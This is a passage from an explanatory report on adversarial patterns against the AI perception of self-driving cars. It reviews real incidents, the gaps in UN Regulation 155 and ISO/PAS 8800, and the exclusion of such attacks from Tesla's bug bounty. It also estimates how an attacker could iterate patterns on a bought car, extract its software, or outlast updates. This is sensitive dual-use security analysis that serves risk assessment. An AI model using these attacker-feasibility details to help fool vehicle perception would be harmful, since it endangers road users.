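The same search found no documented case of someone maliciously using a computed adversarial pattern against a car on a public road. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a failed attempt would leave little to report and investigators could mistake a successful one for an ordinary perception error.

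People interfere with driverless cars by simpler means. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that a man in Denver stopped dozens of Waymo robotaxis by pulling his car in front of them, then boxed them in with cones. He also threw eggs at some. The robotaxis recognised the cones correctly and treated the area as closed, so he didn't need to fool their perception. Waymo put its costs at about $2,000, and the district attorney's office declined to press charges because there was no damage.

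Feldman and colleagues began their study because of 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Those were accidents, and investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause. The US road safety regulator told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that hadn't responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. An attacker could imitate those conditions without any knowledge of the car's network.

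### What the rules require of makers

The European Union has applied UN Regulation No. 155 to all new cars since July 2024. The regulation requires each carmaker to have a certified cybersecurity management system. The carmaker must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, test its protective measures, monitor attacks on cars in use and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The United States doesn't apply the regulation.

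The regulation does not prescribe any test with adversarial images. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, so a vehicle manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a road sign is not a cyber threat.

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from 2024, treats errors by a car's AI as a safety problem, whether or not an attacker caused them. Manufacturers that follow it set safety requirements for AI components, test the components, document why they are safe enough and keep monitoring them after the car goes on sale. It doesn't set a minimum level of resistance to adversarial patches either.

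Manufacturers also might not reward outsiders for finding such weaknesses. When Feldman and colleagues reported their results to Tesla, the company thanked them but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fall outside its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws.

### Whether weak results mean safe cars

The 28 failed combinations show that patterns from published methods, computed on public detectors, are unreliable against these commercial cars. They are much weaker evidence that an attack would fail if the attacker bought or rented the same model and could discard every pattern that didn't work. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car for 42 runs, so an attacker who repeated their tests on C2 would have found two working patterns in an afternoon.

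Designing a new pattern this way would take longer. At three minutes per run, the 1,000 drives that Boloor and colleagues simulated would take 50 hours. The 6,000 queries that Fernandez and colleagues used would take more than 12 days without a break, and the car's display would show only whether it had recognised the sign.

Jing and colleagues showed that attackers can avoid driving the car by extracting its software. Tencent Keen Security Lab found the 2018 Autopilot software unencrypted, which made it easier to study. Encryption would make the software harder to study but wouldn't by itself prevent queries.

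The attacker also has to keep up with software updates, and can't easily tell which version a passing car is running. But an update protects the car only if it changes how the network responds to the adversarial pattern. In *Beyond Crash*, patches made on one version of the driving agent TCP still influenced another. The search found no comparable test on successive versions of a commercial car's software.
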